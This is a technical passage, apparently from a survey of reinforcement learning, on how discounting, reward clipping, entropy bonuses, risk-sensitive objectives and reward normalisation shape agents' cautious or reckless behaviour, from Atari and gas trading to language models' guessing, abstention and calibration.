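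SARSA maximises its average return given how it actually behaves, so it is not risk-averse here. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that if exploration fades while the agent still tries everything often enough, SARSA also converges to the optimal values, which here lead it along the edge. If an engineer instead trains the agent with a constant ε and then switches off exploration, the SARSA agent will keep taking a detour it no longer needs.

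*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compared several variants of Q-learning on the cliff task over 50,000 episodes. Some variants did better than others with a constant ε of 0.1, but the differences almost disappeared when exploration decreased over time.

Agents can also avoid the cliff for other reasons. In *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016), an agent using G-learning avoided the cliff even better than one using a version of SARSA. G-learning penalises departures from a default random policy, much as an entropy bonus does, so its early value estimates account for random moves. We therefore can't tell from the route alone whether an agent dislikes risk, expects to slip or is earning a bonus for randomness.

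*Beyond Expectations* (2024) gets closer to measuring risk aversion by making the two routes almost equally good on average. The agent receives a reward of −1 for falling and +1 for reaching the goal, and the environment sometimes moves it at random. A standard learner and one designed to be risk-averse had nearly the same average returns, 0.484 and 0.479, but the standard learner fell more often. Because the averages are so close, the difference in falls is much better evidence of a difference in risk attitude.

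Average returns can also mislead in the original version of the task, because an agent with a higher average is not necessarily risk-neutral. In *Optimal Transport-Guided Safety in Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a risk-averse form of SARSA had higher and steadier returns than ordinary SARSA and Q-learning. Caution can raise the average when exploring agents keep falling.

### Setting a baseline

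An experiment on discounting, clipping or entropy bonuses needs a baseline that learns in the same way but lacks the feature under test. Suppose an ε-greedy learner takes a fair bet in 22% of rounds without reward clipping and in 30% with it. Clipping has made the learner more willing to gamble, even though it still looks risk-averse when compared with a 50% benchmark.

The baseline must also explore as much as the agent under test. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the share of fair bets from 7% to 22%, with no change in how the learner values risk. An entropy bonus could do the same by bringing the agent back to options that began badly. To separate this effect from a change in how the agent values risk, an experimenter could show both agents the same results for every action, whichever one they chose, and compare their preferences afterwards. This removes the sampling bias, but also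 any real effect that the bonus has through exploration, so a full study would also need to test agents that learn only from their own choices.

The length of the experiment also affects the risk attitudes it measures. The hot stove effect makes learners avoid gambles that begin badly, but the hazard action usually begins well. In a short experiment, the same learner could therefore appear risk-averse about the long shot and risk-seeking about the hazard.

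Small problems leave out much of what could change these results in larger systems. Exact calculations, such as those for survival bandits and the six-target grid, avoid learning errors, and a learner with a table keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. A neural network shares what it learns between situations, so one bad result could make it avoid many similar options, or good results elsewhere could correct the mistake. Experiments with two-armed bandits can't show which will happen. An agent on a small grid can also fall off the cliff hundreds of times and learn from each fall, while an agent in a high-stakes setting may never have experienced the worst outcome in training.

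## Experiments in video games and simulated high-stakes tasks

Video games and physics simulators put an agent in far more situations than a small grid does, but nobody can calculate the best choice in each. Researchers therefore judge most of these agents by their average score. A score can rise or fall for many reasons, so experiments are most useful when researchers also describe what the agents did.

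### Clipped and unclipped agents on 57 games

Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) ran the classic test of reward clipping in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. They trained three versions of Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, on 57 Atari games. One version clipped both its rewards and its prediction errors to between −1 and +1. The other two clipped neither, but one of them used Pop-Art, which keeps rescaling the learning targets to a manageable size without changing the values they represent.

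Without clipping or Pop-Art, the typical size of the network's updates varied by more than six orders of magnitude between games, so no single step size could work for all of them. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art to less than two.

After 200 million frames of training, the researchers ran the best agent for each game through 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes. They converted the results to a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%:

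(agent's score − random score) / |human score − random score|

The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was +0.4 percentage points and the mean was +34. The median is close to zero because roughly as many scores fell as rose, but many of them changed a lot. The Pop-Art agent did far better at *Gopher* and *Centipede* and much worse at *Video Pinball* and *Star Gunner*.

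The agents also played differently. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600 points, but clipping makes it worth the same as a pellet. The agent trained with clipped rewards gave ghosts no more priority than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer, more uniform strategy earned more points in the long run.

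Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the Pop-Art agent's loss in *Time Pilot* to short-sightedness, though it might look like a taste for risk. Both agents used γ = 0.99. Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and agents like these usually choose an action every four frames, or 15 times a second. A reward 12 seconds away therefore keeps about 16% of its weight, and one a minute away keeps about 0.01%. An agent that sees the full size of the mothership's reward but almost none of what follows will pursue it even if this lowers the final score. Clipping happened to hide the reward's full size from the other agent.

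### Where clipping fails and where it helps

Clipping rewards can make a game impossible to solve. Schaul and colleagues give *Bowling* and *Skiing* as examples. In *Skiing*, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step, which clipping turns into −1, so the total reward depends only on the number of steps.

*Skiing* is also hard for agents that see the full rewards. Neural networks usually start with value estimates near zero, which is far too optimistic for a game with such large negative rewards. The estimates took up to 500 million frames to become accurate. When Schaul and colleagues started them near the average return instead, the agent passed human level within 2 billion frames, while Agent57 had needed 78 billion. They call these experiments preliminary and did only three runs per setting.

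Reward clipping still does well on average. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) started with an agent that adjusted its own reward scale, discount factor and timing. They replaced each of these parts in turn with a simpler one and trained each version eight times per game. Replacing Pop-Art, which adjusted the reward scale, with clipping raised the median score across the 57 games, but in some games, including *Centipede*, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor strategy.

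This is one of the few large experiments to change a single design choice at a time, so clipping very likely caused the difference. How it affected the agents is less clear. Hessel and colleagues note that clipping may affect exploration and "risk-propensity" as well as the size of updates, and they leave the question to later research. The scores can't separate these effects, because an agent could score higher either by exploring more effectively or by avoiding unprofitable gambles.

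Schaul and colleagues let an agent choose between clipped and full rewards. Their network learned ten sets of values, one for each combination of clipped or unclipped rewards and five discount factors from 0 to 1. Before each episode, a bandit algorithm picked the set that seemed most likely to produce a high score in full, undiscounted points. When the researchers balanced the size of the prediction errors across the ten sets, the agent did far better than one with a single set. They attribute much of the gain to the agent's option to pursue clipped rewards when that raised the true score.

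In effect, the agent could adopt a different risk attitude for each game. But it chose among these attitudes by average score, so it would not favor one that gave up points to prevent a rare disaster. Schaul and colleagues also trained only one agent per game in each condition, so differences in individual games could be due to chance.

### Rare extremes and many tasks at once

Pop-Art is meant to let a network learn from rare, very large rewards without disrupting what else it has learned. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this by training a small network to convert binary numbers into their numeric values. The numbers ranged from 0 to 1,023, except that every thousandth example was 65,535. Without Pop-Art, the network needed a small step size to keep these large examples from disrupting its learning, and it barely improved between them. With Pop-Art, the best step size was ten times larger,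 and the network learned the smaller numbers much better.

Results were less encouraging in *Asterix*, where the agent occasionally receives a reward of −1,000,000. Schaul and colleagues found that Pop-Art, which follows recent rewards closely, changed its scale abruptly after these losses, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Their own method computes the scale from all of the agent's past experience, and learning stayed stable. A system that may suffer rare, huge losses therefore needs a scale that accounts for them without changing abruptly after each one.

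Scaling matters even more when one network learns many tasks. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained single agents to play all 57 games. The baseline agent, IMPALA, had a median score of 59.7% of human level with clipped rewards but only 0.3% with unclipped rewards, because the games with the largest rewards dominated its updates. Applying Pop-Art separately to each game raised the median to 110.7% with clipping and 107.0% without.

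Scaling returns separately for each task changes how much each task influences learning. Pop-Art gave *Crazy Climber* and *Bowling* a similar influence on the network, although the average return it tracked rose above 2,500 in the first and never exceeded 15 in the second. This suits a benchmark in which every game counts equally. If the tasks were sorting email and dispensing drugs, the same method would remove the information that mistakes in dispensing drugs are much worse. An agent that learned perfectly would still rank its options correctly within each task, but training would not push it to devote more of its limited capacity to the dangerous one.

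Newer agents such as MuZero and DreamerV3 compress or rescale values instead of clipping rewards. The results in *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Time Pilot* therefore show how clipping can change play, but they can't be used to predict how the newest agents behave.

### Changing the discount factor

Hessel and colleagues also compared a hand-tuned discount factor, a learned one and no discounting. The agents without discounting did very badly overall, even though they were trained to maximize the quantity the experimenters measured. The learned discount factor did slightly better than the hand-tuned one.

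One exception was *Bowling*, in which the undiscounted agent beat some of the best agents of the time, including Rainbow. Either the agent's patience or the rewards it trained on could explain this result. It used Pop-Art and trained on the full rewards, while Rainbow trained on clipped rewards, which don't show how many pins a throw knocks down.

The learned horizons varied widely between games. They grew to almost 1,000 steps or more in *Robotank*, *Bank Heist* and *Tutankham*, but shrank during training in *Surround* and *Double Dunk*. A horizon that suits one game can therefore be too short or too long for another, which matters a lot for an agent that faces rare, late losses.

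A small experiment in the same paper suggests how a long horizon can change behaviour. The environment has nine states in a row, and the agent starts in the middle. A step left gives a reward of −1, and a step right gives 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end. Reaching either end finishes the episode, and reaching the right end adds a reward of 9. The agents received the most reward per step with γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

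The reward rules give a far-sighted agent a reason not to finish. Just before the right end, it can step back and forth and gain a little reward each time. With γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth at least 16, while finishing is worth only about 11. With γ = 0.9, it is worth at most about 2, so the agent finishes. This doesn't fully explain the results, because agents with γ = 0.95 also did badly even though finishing was still their best plan. A higher discount factor also makes learning harder, and the experiment measured both effects together.

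A common engineering choice, how long an agent repeats each action, can change the agent's horizon without changing the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 and four frames per action, an Atari agent has a horizon of about 6.7 seconds. If it chooses a new action on every frame, the same γ gives a horizon of 1.7 seconds. Hessel and colleagues therefore warn that a designer who changes the number of repeats has to change γ too.

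Some experiments end the training episode whenever the agent loses a life, even though the game continues. This gives the agent a reason to protect each life as if it were its last, because it can earn no more rewards in that episode after losing one. In a game where sacrificing a life can earn more points, the agent would be too cautious. Hessel and colleagues left this rule out of all their experiments, so it can't explain the differences they found.

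The investment simulation by Moghimi and colleagues is more informative about behaviour because they counted how often agents bought the early goal under each kind of discounting. Atari studies rarely include such counts, although researchers could easily record how often an agent passes up a small, immediate reward or incurs a delayed loss.

### Entropy bonuses in driving and flight

An entropy bonus can help an agent discover a good strategy but also keep it from acting precisely enough to carry it out. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) starts with a small example in which an agent first chooses between two states by picking a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, it must pick a second number, which earns a reward of +1 if it is within 0.1 of zero and −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

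An agent that can control its actions should choose the good state and collect +1. But with a temperature of 1 and before discounting, the soft values are

Good state: ln(0.2 × e¹ + 1.8 × e⁻²⁰) ≈ −0.61

Bad state: ln(2 × e⁻¹) ≈ −0.31

The factors 0.2, 1.8 and 2 are the widths of the ranges of numbers that lead to each reward. The bad state has a higher soft value because the agent can act completely at random there without making things worse. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses an entropy bonus, learned to choose the bad state, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that the researchers ran without a bonus, learned to choose the good one.

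SAC accepts a certain loss because there are few good actions, as in the example of the two corridors. Its choice looks like extreme caution about the possible penalty of 20, but the size of the penalty is not the cause. If the temperature is below about 0.87, the good state has the higher soft value and the agent chooses it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem can arise in any task with continuous actions. Adding suitable states to a task can make an agent with the entropy bonus prefer the worst available policy, without changing which policy earns the most reward. More training does not help, because the bad policy maximizes reward plus entropy.

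They then trained SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks, with five runs each. SAC did worse than PPO at keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a four-rotor drone along a path and controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making a one-legged robot hop.

The drone results depended on how realistic the simulation was. In a simplified version, the agent controlled only total thrust and pitch, and SAC quickly learned to fly. In the realistic version, the agent had to set the speeds of all four rotors, and SAC always failed, while PPO could learn the task.

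In one state where the vehicle was about to leave the track, SAC kept driving forward and steered further off course, while PPO braked and steered back. When the drone had to push upwards to stay on its path, SAC applied too little thrust. In both cases, Zhang and colleagues trained a second value network without the entropy bonus on the data SAC had collected. That network rated the right action highest, so the data were sufficient to identify it, but the bonus led SAC to choose the wrong one.

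SAC and PPO differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of entropy. A better test compares ordinary SAC with SAC-AdaEnt, a modified version that learns values both with and without the entropy bonus. Where the two sets of values differ greatly, SAC-AdaEnt updates its policy using the values without the bonus. The table includes both, along with a version of SAC that adjusts its temperature automatically. Higher numbers are better, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

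| Agent | Vehicle | Drone | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, temperature 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatic temperature | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

In the drone task, SAC-AdaEnt cut the average penalty by almost half and the spread of results by about four-fifths. The vehicle also did better on average, but its results overlapped a lot with those of ordinary SAC. The hopping robot's average score fell by about 6%, and its results became about three times as variable. The automatic temperature helped the vehicle but not the other two. This makes sense if an agent needs precision in some states and exploration in others, because a single temperature applies to every state.

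The entropy bonus led to bolder behaviour in tasks where SAC did well. The hopping robot leaned forward, a risky move that had a lower estimated return at that stage of training but later led to a better way of hopping. In the wall task, PPO moved towards the goal, stopped in front of the wall and explored less and less, while SAC found a way around it.

The same bonus therefore made agents fail at tasks with little room for error and succeed at tasks that required leaving a familiar routine. Neither effect required the agent to value gambles differently. Zhang and colleagues scored the vehicle by its average distance from the target and the track and did not report how often it lost control, so we can't tell whether SAC-AdaEnt prevents rare accidents or mostly improves ordinary driving.

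### Deliberate caution in Atari games

Dabney and colleagues gave IQN a risk attitude by changing which quantile levels it sampled when it picked an action. They tested several such distortions of the sampling on six Atari games, and in some games both risk-averse policies outscored the standard risk-neutral one.

The cautious agents could score higher on average because the neutral IQN agent does not perfectly maximise its expected score. If it did, no cautious agent could beat its average. Like other agents based on DQN, it learns from clipped and discounted rewards, and its estimates contain errors. Caution could partly make up for any of these problems. For example, an agent that avoids losing lives keeps playing and collects more points, including many that lie beyond its discounted horizon. The higher scores are evidence that caution is a useful rule of thumb in some games, but they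 don't show that the cautious agents had better worst cases.

Atari games are also a weak test of attitudes to chance, because most of them are nearly deterministic. In the clipping experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues had to add variety by making the agent do nothing for up to 30 steps at the start and act at random 1% of the time, or about 270 times in a full 30-minute episode. Much of the risk in such a test comes from the agent's own random actions, as in cliff walking.

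Dabney and colleagues mention that the spread in a learned distribution can also come from approximations in the agent's representation. A risk-averse policy may therefore avoid an action whose result is certain. The same policy could behave quite differently in a truly random environment, where the spread would reflect real risk.

IQN also applies its distortion again at every decision. Lim and Malik showed that an agent that does this with CVaR may achieve neither the best static nor the best nested value. Reporting the CVaR of whole-game scores could show how much this matters in practice. It would need no more data than reporting averages, since researchers already run many episodes per agent.

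### Trading gas futures

Financial markets involve more real uncertainty than Atari games. In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Dutch gas prices from 2017 to 2022, a period that includes the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An agent could hold up to ten contracts, betting on a rise or a fall in prices, and could buy or sell up to three a day. Each episode lasted five trading days.

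The researchers trained C51, QR-DQN and IQN to maximise either the average return or the CVaR, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of returns. They repeated the experiment with four training periods, each followed by a test period of 90 calendar days. Profit was the number of contracts held times the daily change in price, with no trading costs.

To measure caution, they counted the days on which an agent held at least seven contracts while the market was volatile, as a percentage of the count for a trader who always held the maximum. The table gives the average profit over the four test periods, with this risk measure in brackets.

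| Training objective | C51 | QR-DQN | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 882 (43%) | 681 (50%) | 666 (61%) |
| CVaR, worst 90% | 596 (36%) | 752 (57%) | 757 (58%) |
| CVaR, worst 70% | 777 (32%) | 873 (67%) | 684 (45%) |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 398 (22%) | 688 (67%) | 357 (32%) |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 242 (35%) | 934 (60%) | 266 (13%) |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 143 (14%) | 671 (64%) | 209 (21%) |

C51 and IQN mostly took fewer large positions as the objective became more pessimistic. At the 70% CVaR level, C51's profit fell by 12% and its risk measure by 11 percentage points, while IQN's risk measure fell by 16 points and its profit rose slightly. At the 10% level, profit fell by 84% for C51 and 69% for IQN. QR-DQN took more large positions under every CVaR objective than under the neutral one, so a CVaR objective did not reliably make an agent more cautious.

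Differences between algorithms were as large as those between objectives. Among four ordinary agents with no explicit risk measure, the share of risky days ranged from 27% to 57%. The agent with the lowest share, a version of DQN that replays surprising experiences more often, took fewer large positions than C51 did at the 70% level. C51 earned a 32% higher average profit than any ordinary agent, but this advantage may not be reliable, because plain DQN earned more than C51 in two of the four periods.

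Hêche and colleagues did not report the CVaR of profits or the largest loss, so it is unclear how much the tail improved, if at all. The results for single periods give a rough check. The neutral C51 agent made at least 51 in every period. At the 70% and 90% levels its worst result was slightly better, at 78 and 125. But at the 10% level it lost 470 in one period, the largest loss of any agent in the study, even though it rarely held large positions on volatile days. IQN at the 10% level earned zero in three periods, which suggests that it didn't trade, and it earned less than the neutral version in all four. Four periods are too few to measure a tail, but they give no sign that training for strong caution protected the trader's money.

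The reward function may be part of the reason. For each contract held, the agent received the day's price change divided by the standard deviation of the last ten changes, including that day's. If prices normally move by about 1 a day, a fall of 10 raises the standard deviation to about 3.1, so the agent's penalty is about 3.2 per contract. A fall of 100 raises the standard deviation to about 30, so the penalty is about 3.3. The agent therefore receives almost the same penalty for a crash ten times as large.

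This reward acts much like clipping. CVaR training optimised the agents for their worst returns, but the reward had already removed most of the information about how bad those returns were in money. The researchers had good reason to use it, because their early attempts to train DQN directly on profit did poorly. They also found that dividing by volatility did not alone make agents cautious, and concluded that it worked mainly as normalisation.

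Scaling down every position gives a simple baseline for judging the trade-off between profit and risk. Without trading costs, profit is proportional to position size. If the neutral C51 agent reduced every position by 40%, it would never hold more than six contracts, so its share of risky days would be zero, and its average profit would be about 529. With the same reduction, the neutral IQN agent would earn about 400. Apart from small rounding effects, both would do better on profit and on the risk measure than any version of the same algorithm trained on the worst 50% or less of returns. A cautious training objective is worth using only if it beats this kind of scaling, for instance by selling before dangerous days while keeping large positions on safe ones.

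## Language models: how grading and reward normalisation affect guessing

Dividing by volatility gave the gas traders almost the same penalty for a large crash as for a small one. Engineers who train language models often go further and give wrong answers no penalty beyond the missed reward.

### Training on checked answers

A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and engineers then train it further with reinforcement learning. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes the usual method for questions with checkable answers. The model writes several answers to a question, a program or a person marks each one right or wrong, and an update makes the right ones more likely.

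Most of these methods treat a whole answer as a single action, so each question is a bandit problem with one decision and no discounting. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is the probability p that the model answers correctly.

### Why any guess is worthwhile

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who bluff in exams. A right answer usually scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p on average, which beats abstaining however small p is. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

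A model that guesses under this scheme is risk-neutral about its grade. It looks reckless to a user because the grade leaves out the harm a wrong answer does, much as limited liability leaves out losses beyond an agent's budget.

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A guess then scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is more than L/(1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, a designer should set

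L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.)

### Telling models the penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions. They first used ordinary grading to score a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Judging by the scores, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions, but also its right answers from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the safeguard.

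They then stated the scoring rule in the prompt, describing it as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors. All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

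Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in maths, medicine and science, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages about −9 points per question.

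Both studies found that models adjusted too little, but one found some adjustment and the other almost none, possibly because they used different questions and wording. The models may have a habit of answering, or they may be overconfident about which answers are right, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The models in both studies date from 2025, so newer ones may adjust better.

### Training with a penalty

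Mohamadi and colleagues also used the penalty in training. They taught a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to solve logic puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. The model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained a separate copy for each of six penalties and kept the other settings the same, apart from small changes for the copy with no penalty, so the penalty very likely caused the differences between the copies.

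With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

That last result is probably a learning failure. At a penalty of 20, answering is better than abstaining only above about 95% confidence, and a model early in training is rarely that reliable. Once it stops answering, it gets no more rewards to learn from, as in the hot stove effect. The copy with a penalty of 10 nearly stopped answering easy puzzles too. Its abstention rate on them reached 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300.

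A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a similar trade-off on competition maths problems. The first three columns of numbers below give its results, and the last three give the average scores that these results imply under different penalties.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 0.89 | 0.77 | −0.25 |
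| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed three-quarters of the errors but lowered the share of right answers by about 26 points, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. In each scoring column, the model trained with that column's penalty does best.

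None of these models has to be risk-averse about its reward. A risk-neutral model should abstain more as the penalty for errors increases, because the penalty brings the training reward closer to the designer's outcome.

Training with a fixed penalty produces a model suited to only one threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model that would adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. Its behaviour shifted in the right direction, but only weakly, and it did not match the specialised models.

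### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model report its confidence and let the user decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer

−q² for a wrong answer

The squared terms are the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting errors. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting p as its confidence.

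Not every scoring rule has both properties. If the designer replaces the Brier score with the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by giving it.

The Brier reward also has a close link to abstention. Imagine that a user's threshold t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that abstaining earns t. If the model's answer counts only when q is at least t, its average reward is

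½ + ½ × (Brier reward)

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the Brier reward from this kind of average. A model trained on this reward is in effect trained for users with every possible threshold. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the idea to uneven weights, so a designer can emphasise the high thresholds that matter in medicine without rewarding the model for misreporting its confidence.

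Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the relevant paragraphs removed. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. It was 0.37 after training on right-or-wrong grades and 0.03 after training with the Brier reward. Accuracy hardly changed, at 63.0% with right-or-wrong grades and 62.1% with the Brier reward. In a separate experiment on maths, the Brier reward lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy went from 72.9% to 72.7%.

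The benefit partly carried over to six sets of questions unlike the ones in training. On these, the calibration error was 0.40 before reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training on right-or-wrong grades and 0.21 after training with the Brier reward. An error of 0.21 is still large for a user deciding whether to trust an answer.

The model also produced longer answers, 249 tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 92, because it wrote about its uncertainty before giving a number. Without this extra text, it used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09. Prompting the ordinary model to write about its uncertainty left the error at 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

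Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained in this way, which abstained when its stated confidence was too low. Both did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained with a penalty did better when errors were penalised, especially when the penalty was high. A confidence score is more flexible, but training with a penalty seems to work better if the designer already knows how serious an error is.

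### Dividing by the standard deviation

The grade is only part of what drives training, because many methods rescale it before updating the model. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and gives each answer the weight

(reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. Subtracting the mean is harmless, but the division changes how much each question counts.

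For 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) in a large group. Ordinary training follows the gradient of p, the direction of change that raises p fastest. GRPO divides this gradient by the standard deviation:

∇p/√(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

Davis and Recht conclude that, for each question, an idealised version of GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of p, the probability of a correct answer. This curve is steep near 0 and 1 and flattest in the middle. Raising p from 1% to 8%, or from 92% to 99%, therefore adds almost twice as much to the objective as raising it from 50% to 60%, even though the last change produces more right answers.

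This is not a risk attitude in the usual sense. When rewards are only 0 or 1, p determines the whole distribution of rewards for a question, so every agent that prefers 1 to 0 ranks policies for that question in the same order, whether it is risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. The curve matters only when one network must balance many questions. Davis and Recht note that even then, a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would have the same best policy under any increasing function of p.

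Real groups also weaken the effect. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. With p = 1% and eight answers, this happens about 92% of the time. When exactly one answer is right, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that the division enlarges the update by about 3 times in a group of 8 and up to 10 times in groups of 64 to 128. In the idealised objective, a question at p = 1% gets five times the weight of one at 50%, but under Davis and Recht's exact formula for groups of eight, it gets only about 1.4 times the weight.

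A small experiment is consistent with this. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on school maths problems. Standard GRPO reached 52.6% accuracy. A version without either the division or a separate adjustment for answer length reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. Training lasted only 80 steps, so a difference could still appear later.

Grouping also affects how a model learns to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) considers a group of two answers, an abstention and a wrong answer. If both earn −1, neither is better than the group mean, so the model learns nothing from them. If abstaining earns 0, the model becomes more likely to abstain. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two weights in this group +1 and −1, whether the penalty for the wrong answer is 1 point or 100. This division can therefore be a problem for a designer who wants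 the size of the penalty to matter. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of GRPO that omits it.

### Forecasting chance events

Dividing by the standard deviation does more damage when a model has to forecast events that are partly random. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had models state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. This reward favours honest forecasts, but the division made the models overconfident.

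Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 80%. If the event happens, a forecast of 82% scores only slightly better than one of 78%. If it doesn't happen, the gap between their scores is about four times as large. But the standard deviation of the scores is also about four times as large, so dividing by it removes the difference. Relative to excess caution, overconfidence is then penalised only a quarter as much as it should be.

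The best forecast under these new weights is about 94%. Once the forecasts cluster there, the same calculation gives about 98%, so they keep moving towards certainty. In general, GRPO favours a forecast whose odds are roughly the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecast. A model that starts with forecasts around 50% moves towards the true probability at first and then past it.

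In a simulation with known probabilities, Bereket and Leskovec found that models trained with GRPO ended up giving the highest forecast available when the true chance was above 50% and the lowest when it was below. They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters on real experimental data to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without its division by the standard deviation of rewards. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% each forecast falls.

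*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast real events, leaves out the division for this reason. It also proves that when an event has several possible outcomes, the distortion can flatten a forecast instead of sharpening it, or shift probability between outcomes.

Even a risk-neutral model can make reckless decisions later if its forecast is overconfident, because rounding a small chance of disaster down to zero has the same effect as never having seen the disaster.

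### Training for the best of several answers

Users can often generate several answers and keep the best. Researchers call the chance that at least one of k answers is right pass@k. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single answer is right. For rewards other than 0 and 1, *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the corresponding objective is the expected highest reward among k answers.

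This objective depends mainly on the upper tail of the score distribution. Suppose one policy always scores 0.5, while another scores 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.2. But the best of eight answers averages 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83 under the second policy and is still 0.5 under the first. The second policy does better on this objective when k is at least 4.

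Taking the best of k attempts is a distortion of the kind used in distributional learning, d(u) = u^(1/k), which shifts every quantile level upwards. Even with k = 2, the hazard is worth 0.99 and beats the safe action, because both attempts fail only 1 time in 10,000. Training this way makes sense for proofs or programs that somebody can check before using. If the model acts only once, or if a failed attempt does harm, the same training makes it reckless.

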